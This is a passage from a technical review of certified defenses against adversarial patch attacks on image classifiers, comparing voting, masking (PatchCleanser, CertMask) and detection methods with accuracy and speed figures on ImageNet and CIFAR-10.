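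The new network was faster and more accurate. With 19-pixel bands and 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet, a small vision transformer had 63.5% clean and 31.6% certified accuracy, compared with 51.5% and 18.3% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. Part of this gap comes from the band width. When Salman and colleagues also trained the ResNet on 37-pixel bands, its certified accuracy rose to about 27%, six points below the transformer. The original results had also suffered from training for too long, which made the network overfit to the bands in its training images.

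Larger transformers did better still. The largest, ViT-B, had 69.3% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy with 19-pixel bands. Widening the bands to 37 pixels at test time raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%.

A further speedup comes from using only every t-th band. If t divides the image width, a patch touches at most

⌈(m + s − 1) / t⌉

of the remaining bands, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (The paper prints t in place of s in the numerator, which appears to be a slip.) With every tenth band, 19-pixel bands and ViT-B, the defense labeled 1,024 images in 3.2 seconds instead of 31.5. Clean accuracy fell by one point to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 36.9%. It was also 36.9% for smaller patches of 23 × 23 pixels, because the formula gives five exposed votes for both sizes. However, 224 is not a multiple of 10, so if the last bands wrap around,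 a patch at the left edge can touch a sixth one. The true certified accuracy may therefore be slightly lower.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, trained their transformer, ECViT, in three stages to infer what surrounds a visible band of an image. In the first stage, it receives about 60% of each image and predicts a coded description of the whole. In the second, it receives 30% and predicts 60%. In the third, it receives only a narrow band and predicts 30%. It also learns to label the image in every stage. Training in all three stages instead of one raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 38.8% to 41.7% for 32 × 32 patches.

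ECViT also processes many bands in a single pass, without letting information flow between them. Its clean accuracy is 78.6%, about three points below that of an undefended ViT-B. Chen and colleagues report that its certified accuracy is almost 10 points higher than that of their ordinary ViT-B baseline, which reached only 31.9%. The ViT-B that Salman and colleagues trained reached 38.2% with the same band width, and ECViT's gain over that model is about 3.5 points.

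### Networks with small receptive fields

Column smoothing runs a network once for every band, but a network with small receptive fields can produce all its votes in one pass. One such network is BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge designed to make image classifiers easier to interpret. It computes a separate set of label scores for each small window of the image and averages them. According to *DetectorGuard* (2021), the three versions of BagNet use windows of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 and 33 × 33 pixels. The receptive field of a ResNet-50 is 483 × 483 pixels, larger than an entire 224 × 224 image.

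A patch can change the scores only in windows it overlaps. With one window centered on every pixel, an m × m patch overlaps up to (m + r − 1)² windows of size r × r. For a 5 × 5 patch and 9 × 9 windows, that is up to 169 of the 1,024 windows in a CIFAR-10 image.

Even with small windows, a patch could change which class has the highest average by giving a few windows enormous scores. Suppose each of 100 windows gives "stop" a score of 1 and "yield" a score of 0. If a patch raises the "yield" score to 1,000 in four windows, the average for "yield" becomes 40 and "yield" wins. Three defenses prevent this in different ways.

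**Clipped BagNet**, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), limits each window's scores to a fixed range before averaging. With a range of 0 to 1 in the example, the four altered windows can raise the average for "yield" to at most 0.04, while the average for "stop" remains at least 0.96. To certify an image, the defense assumes that the affected windows give the right label the lowest possible score and a rival label the highest.

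For each label, *PatchGuard* (2020) instead finds the block of neighboring windows that contributes most to the label's score and leaves that block out. An attacker who concentrates evidence for "yield" in one place therefore loses most of it. "Stop" also loses its strongest block, but enough evidence remains for it to win if that evidence is spread across the image.

The removed block has a fixed size, and the guarantee fails for larger patches. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, a model set up for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image certified 26.0% of images at that size and none at 3%. A different model, set up for 3% patches, certified 19.7%. Column smoothing loses accuracy gradually as the patch grows, so it is safer when the defender can only guess the patch's size.

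**BagCert**, by Metzen and Yatsura, turns each score into a vote. A window votes for every label whose score is zero or higher, and the defense counts the votes. They also tightened the certificate. The theorem for column smoothing assumes that every exposed vote belongs to the winner, but some may already belong to the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing from those. BagCert looks at each patch position separately and requires that

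the winner's lead among untouched votes > the number of exposed votes.

The stricter count matters in close cases. Suppose 23 of the 32 bands in the earlier example vote for "cat" and 9 for "dog". The lead of 14 fails the original condition, which requires 16. But if the "dog" votes are spread evenly around the image, every stretch of eight neighboring bands contains at least two of them. The attacker can then take at most six votes from "cat", which still wins 17 to 15, so the image is safe. Metzen and Yatsura found that this condition typically raises certified accuracy by about three points for the same model.

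BagCert also trains the network directly for certification by increasing the correct label's lead in the vote, whereas Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and column smoothing train a network for ordinary accuracy on windows or bands, then tune the certification settings separately. Votes of 0 or 1 have no useful gradient, so BagCert's training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy, compared with 83.8% and 57.6% for column smoothing. It certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds.

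### Accuracy and speed compared

The next table compares these methods for 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet and 4 × 4 patches on CIFAR-10. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Most come from the comparisons by Salman and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. BagCert's running time is calculated from the seven minutes for 50,000 ImageNet images that Sharma and colleagues cite.

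| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Seconds per 1,024 ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing, original network | 44.4% / 14.0% | 83.9% / 56.2% | 149.5 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% / 7.1% | 84.2% / 9.3% | 3.1 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% / 26.0% | 84.6% / 57.7% | 3.1 |
| BagCert | 46.0% / 23.0% | 86.0% / 64.9% | 8.6 |
| Column smoothing with ViT-B | 73.2% / 38.2% | 90.8% / 67.6% | 58.7 |
| The same, 19-pixel bands, every tenth band | 68.3% / 36.9% | – | 3.2 |
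| ECViT-B | 78.6% / 41.7% | 93.5% / 76.4% | 40.5 |

For comparison, an undefended ResNet-50 labels 1,024 images in 0.67 seconds with 76.1% accuracy, and an undefended ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds and reaches 81.8%. The running times come from different graphics processors, so small differences mean little.

The CIFAR-10 results favor the transformers because of pretraining, which is unrelated to voting. Both teams started from networks already trained on ImageNet, because transformers learn poorly from CIFAR-10 alone, while the original column smoothing network was trained only on CIFAR-10. When Salman and colleagues also started from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, it reached 86.4% clean and 59.0% certified accuracy, so the transformer itself accounts for less of the improvement than it appears to in the table.

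### Random crops and tilted stickers

Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed a defense that labels random crops of the image and takes a vote. The count of votes a patch can affect is similar to that for blocks. A 32 × 32 image has 25 × 25 = 625 possible crops of 8 × 8 pixels, and a 5 × 5 patch near the center overlaps 12 × 12 = 144 of them, or 23%. Crops don't wrap around the edges, so a patch in the center overlaps more of them than one in a corner. A defense that draws crops at random also has to allow for sampling error in its certificate.

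According to Salman and colleagues, this method performs about as well as the original column smoothing but has better guarantees when the attacker can transform the patch. Sharma and colleagues report that its evaluation measured certified accuracy with and without affine transformations, which include rotating, stretching and slanting the patch. These transformations approximate how a flat sticker looks to a camera from an angle.

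The geometry suggests why crops would do better here. If a transformation changes a 5 × 5 patch into one that is 10 pixels wide and 3 high, the number of four-pixel bands it touches rises from 8 to 13, or 63%. The number of 8 × 8 crops it touches rises from 144 to 17 × 10 = 170, only 18%, because the patch's smaller height offsets much of its added width. The test still uses digitally transformed patches, without a printer or camera.

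### What a narrow view misses

All these defenses depend on small parts of an image being recognizable on their own. On ImageNet, switching from whole images to 19-pixel bands lowered clean accuracy by about 25 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 12 for a ViT-B. Some of this loss is unavoidable. A band through the edge of a speed limit sign contains part of the red ring but not the number, so a classifier that sees only that band can't distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80.

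Small objects are a more serious problem for certification. In the photograph of the road junction, the stop sign is about 63 pixels wide, so 63 + 19 − 1 = 81 of the 224 bands contain part of it. Suppose, optimistically, that all 81 vote for "stop sign" and the others abstain, which gives a lead of 81. A 32 × 32 sticker can change 50 votes, so certification requires a lead of 100. The image can't be certified unless some bands that show only road, trees or sky also vote for "stop sign".

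In general, bands that contain part of an object can certify its label on their own only if the object is at least 2m + s − 1 pixels wide, which is 82 pixels for this sticker and band width. The largest square patch that the 63-pixel sign could withstand is 22 pixels wide, or about 26 cm on a real 75 cm sign. BagCert's tighter condition doesn't help when the sticker is in the middle of the sign, because all the exposed bands then vote for "stop sign".

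Cropping the photograph to the sign before classification would solve this, since every band would then contain part of the sign. But another program would have to find the sign first, and a sticker could interfere with that step.

### Guaranteeing a place among the top k labels

A shopping app that lists the products that best match a photograph may only need the right one to appear among the first k. PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet can certify this by comparing the right label with each rival separately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that these comparisons count the attacker's votes more than once.

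In their example, 17 parts of an image cast 9 votes for "panda", 4 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". A patch touches three parts that voted for "panda", which leaves "panda" with 6 secure votes. If the attacker gives all three exposed votes to either "cat" or "dog", that rival has 7 and overtakes "panda". Since either rival could do this, the older method treats third place as possible and certifies "panda" only for k = 3. But raising both rivals to 6 would take four votes, and the attacker has only three, so "panda" is certain to stay in the top two.

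Their method, CostCert, applies this reasoning to every patch position. Let a be the number of untouched votes for the right label, and let b₁, …, b_k be the untouched votes of its k strongest rivals. The label is certain to stay in the top k if

(a − b₁) + … + (a − b_k) > the number of exposed votes,

where any negative difference counts as zero. Jia and colleagues used a similar argument for the L0 ball, but with vote shares for the whole image. CostCert can use the exact votes outside each patch position. It doesn't need to try every way of dividing the exposed votes among the rivals, because the k strongest are always the cheapest to raise.

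The gain is largest for big patches. With 19-pixel bands, a 96 × 96 patch exposes 114 of the 224 votes in an ImageNet image. That is more than the 110 left untouched, so no certificate for a single label is possible. Comparing the right label with each rival separately doesn't help for larger k either. Any of the 999 rivals could receive all 114 exposed votes, so this method counts all of them as able to beat the right label. It can certify only k = 1,000, which is trivial because the dataset has only 1,000 labels. But if all 110 untouched votes are for the right label, raising two rivals to the same level would take 220 votes, and only 114 are exposed, so CostCert can certify that label for k = 2.

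Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran PatchGuard with a vision transformer on ImageNet. For 32 × 32 patches, at least half of the images had a certificate for k = 1. At 80 × 80, the median image needed k = 1,000, and at 96 × 96, every image did. CostCert still reached up to 57.3% certified accuracy for the 96 × 96 patch, which covers 18% of a 224 × 224 image.

This guarantee is more useful for a list of search results than for a car, which has to act on one label. Defenses that mask out the patch certify more images for a single label, but Zhou and colleagues point out that these defenses can't certify a top-k list, because the proofs require every masked copy of the image to receive the right label.

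## Masking the patch out

PatchCleanser, the defense by Xiang and colleagues, reverses the approach of a voting defense by hiding one small square of the image and giving the rest to an ordinary classifier. If the square covers the whole sticker, the classifier receives no adversarial pixels and usually predicts the right label. However, the sticker's location is unknown, so there is no direct way to tell which square covers it.

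### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser uses a fixed collection of masks called a covering mask set. For every allowed patch, at least one mask in the set completely hides it. For 32 × 32 patches on a 224 × 224 image, 36 masks are enough. The defense then labels an image in up to three stages.

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
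2. If they disagree, it finds the most frequent label and tests every mask that produced a different one. It leaves this dissenting mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If these 36 labels all agree, it returns that label.
3. If no dissenting mask passes the test, it returns the most frequent label from the first stage.

For example, suppose a stop sign fills most of a photograph and carries a sticker that makes the classifier output "speed limit". For most sticker positions, only one of the 36 masks hides the sticker completely. The classifier outputs "stop" with that mask, "yield" with one that covers half the sticker, and "speed limit" with the other 34, so a simple vote would result in "speed limit".

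PatchCleanser tests the two masks that gave minority labels. With the "yield" mask in place, one of the second masks hides the whole sticker and changes the label to "stop". Because the labels differ, the defense rejects "yield". With the "stop" mask in place, the sticker is already hidden. If the classifier can still recognize the sign with a second square hidden, all 36 labels are "stop" and the defense returns "stop".

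### Why the output cannot change

The guarantee depends on a property that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. A clean image has this property if the classifier gives the true label y to every copy of it with two masks on it, including copies where the two masks coincide and act as one. No allowed patch can then change PatchCleanser's output for that image. To see why, let h be a mask that completely hides the patch.

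1. A copy that includes h is the same array with or without the patch, because h blanks every pixel the attacker changed. The classifier therefore labels it y.
2. If the defense returns a unanimous label in the first stage, that label must be y, because h is one of the masks.
3. If it returns the label of a dissenting mask, all the second-round labels for that mask agreed. One of the second masks was h, and that copy has the label y, so the returned label is y.
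4. If it returns the most frequent label, every dissenting mask failed its test. Suppose the most frequent label were wrong. Then h would be a dissenting mask, and all its second-round copies would have the label y. It would have passed the test, which is a contradiction.

The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture, so PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. It also needs no simulated patches. To certify a labeled test image, Xiang and colleagues classify the clean image with every pair of masks and check that every prediction matches the true label.

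An image loses its certificate if the network mislabels any of these copies, even when no attack on the image would succeed. Of 1,000 ImageNet images, 63.6% had a certificate. PatchCleanser correctly classified 77.2% of the images under a patch attack with 100 optimization steps at one position, and 69.9% with 200 steps and ten positions. The attack targeted the undefended network, so one designed for PatchCleanser might lower its accuracy further.

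### How large the masks have to be

Let n be the image width, p the patch width and k the number of mask positions per axis. The distance s between neighboring masks and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33

m = p + s − 1 = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64.

A 32-pixel patch can start at any of 193 columns. A 64-pixel mask that starts at column i hides every patch that starts between columns i and i + 32, so the next mask can start at i + 33. Counting from zero, the masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back so that it ends at the image's edge. Using the same six positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks. These form 630 pairs of different masks, so there are 36 + 630 = 666 masked copies to classify.

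Each mask covers 8% of the image, four times the area of a 2% patch. The defense can certify an image against such a patch only if the classifier recognizes the image with any two of these squares missing.

Smaller masks would hide less, but the defense would need many more of them. If each mask were the size of the patch, the defense would need one at each of the 37,249 positions, which makes about 694 million pairs. With only two positions per axis, the defense needs four masks and checks ten copies, but each mask is 128 pixels wide and two of them can hide 63% of the image.

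Small objects are a problem for masking, as they were for voting. In the photograph of the road junction, a single mask can hide the whole stop sign. The image then cannot be certified unless the classifier can infer the sign from its surroundings. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was generally higher for larger objects. It also varied by object type, from 4% for screens to 100% for hamsters.

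### Accuracy and running time on ImageNet

With a ViT-B vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy against 2% patches, compared with 41.7% for ECViT, the best voting defense. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than one point below the undefended network's 84.8%. With a ResNet-50, PatchCleanser had 53.0% certified and 81.6% clean accuracy, although the two networks' clean accuracies differed by only 2.5 points without a defense. Xiang and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its greater robustness to masked pixels.

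PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, while the undefended transformer took 17. That is the time needed for about 40 ordinary predictions. The first round uses 36, so few clean images can have needed a second round. A patch that causes many disagreements can raise the number of predictions to 666. With four masks instead of 36, the defense took 79 milliseconds and still had 82.7% clean accuracy, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

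The table shows certified accuracy for several patch sizes, always with 36 masks.

| Patch size | Share of the image | Mask width | Share hidden by one mask | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 64 | 8% | 62.1% |
| 39 × 39 | 3% | 69 | 9% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 90 | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 130 | 34% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy was still above 80% for 112 × 112 patches.

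The table also shows that overestimating the patch's area fourfold lowers certified accuracy by 16 points but hardly changes clean accuracy. The certificate depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for 64 × 64 patches certifies 46.1% of images even if the actual sticker measures 32 × 32.

Underestimating the patch's size is worse, because the proof fails for some positions. With the 64-pixel masks, a 33-pixel patch that starts at column 32 extends one pixel beyond the first mask and starts one pixel before the second. No mask hides it completely, so two-mask correctness no longer guarantees the label.

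### Other shapes and several patches

The proof only requires that some mask hides everything the attacker changed, so the same algorithm can handle other shapes if the defender adds suitable masks. Xiang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who may use any rectangle of up to 502 pixels, 1% of the image. This includes a line one pixel thick across the whole picture. There are thousands of such rectangles, but each fits inside at least one of six shapes (height × width):

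5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5.

For example, a rectangle that is 6 to 12 pixels high is at most 502/6 ≈ 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside the second shape. The defense builds masks for all six shapes and combines them into one set. Certification checks every pair of masks in the set, including pairs of different shapes.

On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, about 18 points lower than the 68.2% for 1% squares only. But column smoothing with vertical bands can't certify anything against a line across the whole width.

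To handle K patches, the defense uses all combinations of K masks, so that at least one combination hides every patch. It treats each combination as one larger mask. Certification checks copies of the image covered by pairs of these combinations, so a copy can have up to 2K masks, or four for two patches.

Certified accuracy on 500 images was 45.8% against two squares anywhere in the image, each covering 1% of it. It was 63.2% against one square covering 2%, which changes about the same number of pixels. Two separate patches are harder to certify because four masks, each covering about 6% of the image, can hide different parts of the object.

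The computation also grows quickly with the number of patches. With 36 masks per patch, there are 666 different copies to check for one patch, 66,711 for two and about 41 million for four. This makes the method impractical for certifying against several scattered stickers, unless one larger mask can hide them all.

### Training the network to ignore masks

Certified accuracy depends on how well the classifier labels images with missing squares, and training can improve this. Xiang and colleagues trained with Cutout, a common technique that blanks out random squares in the training images, using two 128 × 128 squares per image. For the ResNet, this raised certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10. The transformer gained less than three points on ImageNet, where it already reached 59.4% without Cutout.

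Random squares often miss the object, so the network learns little from them. Saha, Yu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), instead trained on the pairs of masks that caused the largest classification errors. Finding the worst pair exactly would take 666 predictions for each training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, takes 71 by finding the worst single mask and then the worst second mask to add to it.

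A faster version tries nine large masks, selects the worst, and then tries the four smaller masks that together cover the same area. It repeats this search for the second mask, for a total of 26 trials. In a test with a ResNet and nine masks, this training let the defense certify 51.2% of ImageNet images against patches covering 3% of the image. Training with random pairs of the defense's own masks gave 45.1%, and an exhaustive search for the worst pair gave 51.6%, only 0.4 points more than the faster search.

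With a ViT-B and 36 masks, Greedy Cutout raised certified accuracy against 3% patches from 58.1% to 62.3%. Against 2% patches it rose from 61.2% to 63.1%, and against 1% patches by only 0.4 points. Clean accuracy fell by slightly more than one point in each case, probably because the network relies less on details that a mask can hide and so benefits less from them when nothing is hidden.

Such training matters even more for traffic signs, because the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another is small and central. When Saxena and colleagues applied a single mask to GTSRB images, a small, normally trained network misclassified about 3% of them with the mask at the border and 50% to 59% with it at each of four central positions. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test had a certificate.

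Saxena and colleagues then trained on random pairs of the defense's masks, taking one mask from the middle of the image half the time. The small network's certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5%, a gain similar to that of their ResNet-50.

These gains are relative to a network never trained on masked images, whereas PatchCleanser is normally trained with Cutout. Xiang and colleagues found a comparable gain on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where Cutout alone raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Some or even most of the improvement on traffic signs might therefore come from training on masked images in general, rather than from the choice of masks.

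### Reducing the number of predictions

The second round can take a lot of computation under attack, since each dissenting mask may need 36 more predictions. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative called challenger masking, which has the same certificate but takes much less computation in the worst case.

After the first round, the defense picks two masks that gave different labels, a current candidate and a challenger, and classifies the image with both applied. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger replaces the candidate. Otherwise the defense discards the challenger. It repeats this until all remaining masks give the same label.

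Two-mask correctness ensures that every copy that includes h, the mask that hides the patch, has the label y. So h wins every comparison, whether it is the candidate or the challenger. It remains in the pool until the end, and the final label must be y. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions.

The drawback is lower clean accuracy. On images without two-mask correctness, the modified algorithm can return a wrong label from one mask if a few two-mask predictions agree with it. This happens less often with the original algorithm, which returns a dissenting label only if all 36 second-round predictions agree.

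Using a network with small receptive fields can also save time. BagCert, which uses one, is almost 50 times as fast as PatchCleanser on ImageNet but certifies less than half as many images. *PatchCURE* (2023) treats clean accuracy, certified accuracy and speed as a three-way trade-off. Its framework works with networks of both small and large receptive fields, and has settings that let a defender give up some accuracy for speed or the reverse.

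### Estimating an unknown patch size

All these defenses need a limit on the patch size before they process the image. In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to estimate the size from the attacked image, assuming that the patch covers at most a quarter of it.

Their method starts with masks at least that large and runs two rounds of masking. If all second-round labels for some first mask agree, it takes that label as correct. It then repeats the process with smaller and smaller masks. As long as some first mask still gives this label consistently, the method treats the masks as large enough to hide the patch. When none does, it passes the previous mask size to PatchCleanser as its estimate.

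The estimates in their tests were always too large, which is safe but costly. These are the results on ImageNet with a vision transformer.

| Actual patch width | Estimated width | Certified accuracy with the actual width | Certified accuracy with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| 50 | 85 | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| 70 | 107 | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| 110 | 141 | 22.0% | 9.6% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with the transformer was only 10% to 13%, close to guessing among ten categories, so those results are weak evidence about the method.

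The proof assumes that the patch misleads the classifier whenever any of its pixels is visible. Yang and colleagues simulated patches with this property, but a real patch may stop working when a mask covers most of it. The label then stays consistent even though the mask is too small, so the method may underestimate the patch's size.

Even if the assumption holds, the estimate can't extend the guarantee to more images. If an image has two-mask correctness for the largest masks, the first step already finds the right label for every patch up to a quarter of the image. If it doesn't, the first step may choose a wrong label, and all later steps compare their results with that label. A defender who needs a guarantee therefore has to assume a maximum patch size, and assuming a larger one lowers certified accuracy.

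### Is one round of masks enough?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the second round of masking. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser.

CertMask chooses its masks so that at least k of them, instead of just one, completely hide each possible patch. A mask of width M hides a patch of width w if the patch's center is at least w/2 from each edge of the mask. Each mask therefore hides every patch whose center lies within a square M − w pixels wide. Lyu and colleagues arrange the masks so that every point in the image lies in at least k of these squares.

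The defense classifies each masked copy once. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the most frequent label.

With n masks, CertMask makes n predictions, whereas the number of pairs in double masking grows with n². But CertMask needs far more masks. For a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks and k = 6, so each mask accounts for a square only 16 pixels wide, and their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser uses 36 larger masks and needs at most 666 predictions, or about 40 for an average clean image.

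The accuracy claim has a more serious problem, which is that none of the paper's four theorems shows that the vote returns the right label. The theorems concern the geometry: when a mask hides a patch, how many masks k-fold coverage requires, and how close one of the arrangements comes to this minimum.

If the classifier labels every single-mask copy of the clean image correctly, coverage guarantees that at least six copies of the attacked image keep the right label. But the patch is at least partly visible in the other 1,170 copies, so the attacker may be able to change their labels. Suppose 1,169 of them become "speed limit" and one remains "stop". Then "stop" occurs seven times instead of exactly six, and CertMask returns the most frequent label, "speed limit".

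A better voting rule can't solve this, because the single-mask labels don't contain enough information. Let A and B be two distant regions of the image. Suppose the six masks that hide A give the label "stop" and all the others give "yield". This result has at least two possible explanations:

- The photograph shows a stop sign with a patch at A. The six masks that hide the patch give the right label.
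- The photograph shows a yield sign with a patch at B. The masks that hide B give the right label, and so do most others, but the attacker designed the patch so that the six masks over A produce "stop".

In both cases, the classifier may be right on every single-mask copy of the clean image, and CertMask returns "stop". The labels are identical, so any rule that uses only them must fail in one case.

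Double masking can distinguish a stop sign with a patch at A from a yield sign with a patch at B. It keeps a mask over A and adds one over B. The label remains "stop" in the first case, but changes to "yield" in the second because the added mask removes the patch. This is why PatchCleanser's proof requires the classifier to label the image correctly under pairs of masks. A certificate has to rule out a patch that produces such a precise pattern of labels, even though one may be hard to build.

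Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that repeated coverage adds little. One of their arrangements places the same masks six times. For 3% patches, it has 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, the same as the arrangement that covers each patch only once. An ordinary network gives the same label each time it receives the same masked image, so the five repetitions provide no new information.

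CertMask's reported 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, which only has to raise an alert. Correct labels under single masks can be enough for that kind of defense. CertMask's figure may therefore describe a weaker property than certified recovery, which guarantees that the defended model still returns the right label. Without a proof for the vote, the figure shouldn't count as an improvement on PatchCleanser. If the aim is to keep computation proportional to the number of masks, challenger masking already does so with a valid proof.

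### Best certified results

In 2025, *PatchDEMUX* still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified defenses for single-label classifiers. The table compares the ImageNet results for a ViT-B, with clean accuracy measured in the 2% setting.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
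| PatchCleanser, retrained by Saha and colleagues | 83.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% | 58.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout (Saha and colleagues) | 82.0% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| CertMask, without a proof for its vote (Lyu and colleagues) | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

Lyu and colleagues quote a slightly higher result for Greedy Cutout against 2% patches, with 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy. Among these methods, certified recovery with a complete proof reaches about 63% to 65% accuracy against a 2% patch. On CIFAR-10, Greedy Cutout has a certified accuracy of 92.0% against 2.4% patches, compared with 76.4% for ECViT against slightly smaller ones.

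## Certified detection and certificates for inputs that may already be patched

Recovery is difficult because the defense must pick the correct label from several that conflict. A defense that can abstain avoids this problem by raising an alert whenever its labels conflict and leaving the decision to a person or a backup system. Certified detection guarantees that any patch that changes the label also triggers an alert.

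### Sliding a mask across the image

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) proposed a detector for patches of up to 5 × 5 pixels. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image, it slides a gray 7 × 7 square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies each of the 22 × 22 = 484 covered copies. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so nine neighboring positions, in a 3 × 3 block, hide the patch completely, and the attacker cannot influence the predictions at those positions.

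The defense then looks at every 3 × 3 block of predictions. A block votes for a label if all nine predictions agree on it, and abstains otherwise. If all the votes are for one label, the defense returns that label. If two labels receive votes, it raises an alert.

If every block votes for the right label on the clean image, the block that hides the patch still votes for it under attack. The defense raises an alert if any other block votes for a different label, and otherwise returns the right label. A single abstention on the clean image breaks this certificate, because the patch might lie under that block. The attacker could then turn all the other votes to one wrong label without causing a conflict.

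The proof has a gap at the image's border if the grid is built as McCoyd and colleagues describe. Only one position of the square hides a patch in the corner, so an attacker can make the only block that contains that position abstain. Letting the square extend past the image's edge would close the gap.

The full version of the defense tolerates some disagreement. It drops the lowest of the nine confidence scores (the probabilities the network gives to a label) and lets the block vote if the average of the rest reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes more blocks abstain, so there are fewer false alerts but more places to hide a patch. On CIFAR-10, McCoyd and colleagues certified 77.6% of images with a clean accuracy of 78.8%, or 43.8% with a clean accuracy of 92.4%. They count an alert on a clean image as an error.

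### Why one mask is enough

Later detectors use a covering mask set, as PatchCleanser does. They classify the whole image and a copy with each mask applied, and raise an alert if any copy's label differs from the whole image's. A clean image with true label y has a detection certificate if every masked copy has label y. If a patch changes the whole image's label to something other than y, the copy whose mask hides the patch still has label y, so the defense raises an alert.

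For a 32 × 32 patch, PatchCleanser's recovery certificate requires 666 correct predictions, 36 with one mask and the rest with two. A detection certificate requires only the 36 one-mask predictions to be correct. With the same network and masks, detection therefore certifies every image that recovery does, and usually more.

Xiang and colleagues compared Minority Reports, a detector, with PatchCleanser on ImageNet, using the same masks for both and a patch covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images, while PatchCleanser certified 62.1%. But Minority Reports reached that figure by raising more alerts on clean images. When both defenses had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each certified about 60%, even though Minority Reports offers a weaker guarantee.

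### Forcing the alert

A detection certificate doesn't guarantee that the system will keep working. An attacker may be able to design a patch that makes the model's predictions differ across the masked copies, causing the defense to raise an alert every time it processes the object. Whether this matters depends on what happens after the alert.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a wanted person who puts an adversarial sticker on their face to pass as someone else at a face-recognition checkpoint. An alert would send them to the human inspector they hoped to avoid, so they gain nothing by triggering one.

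A sticker on a road sign can trigger an alert in every passing car, and a car's next camera frame will usually contain the sticker too. The alert does little harm if the car falls back on a map for the speed limit, but if the car makes an emergency stop, the attacker can easily block the road. Detection is acceptable when the fallback is safe even when used often, and when the attacker has no interest in triggering it.

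### The right label without an alert

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger guarantee called unwavering certification. For every allowed patch, the defended model must return the same label as for the clean image without raising an alert.

Adding a one-mask detector to PatchCleanser wouldn't achieve this. PatchCleanser needs its second round of masks only when the first-round labels disagree, and the detector raises an alert whenever they disagree. So users would get an alert every time PatchCleanser had to recover a label, even if the recovered label was right.

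CrossCert runs two recovery defenses, PatchCleanser and a voting defense like column smoothing. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alert if the voting defense gives a different one. If both defenses have a recovery certificate for an image and agree on its label, no allowed patch can change either label or trigger an alert. If only the voting defense has a certificate, a patch may change PatchCleanser's label, but the two labels will then differ and CrossCert will raise an alert.

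CrossCert can also certify detection for some images even when neither defense has a recovery certificate. It checks whether a patch at any one position could push both defenses to the same wrong label. This raised certified detection on ImageNet from 61.1% to 63.2% for 2% patches. The table gives the vision transformer results.

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Unwavering |
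|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |

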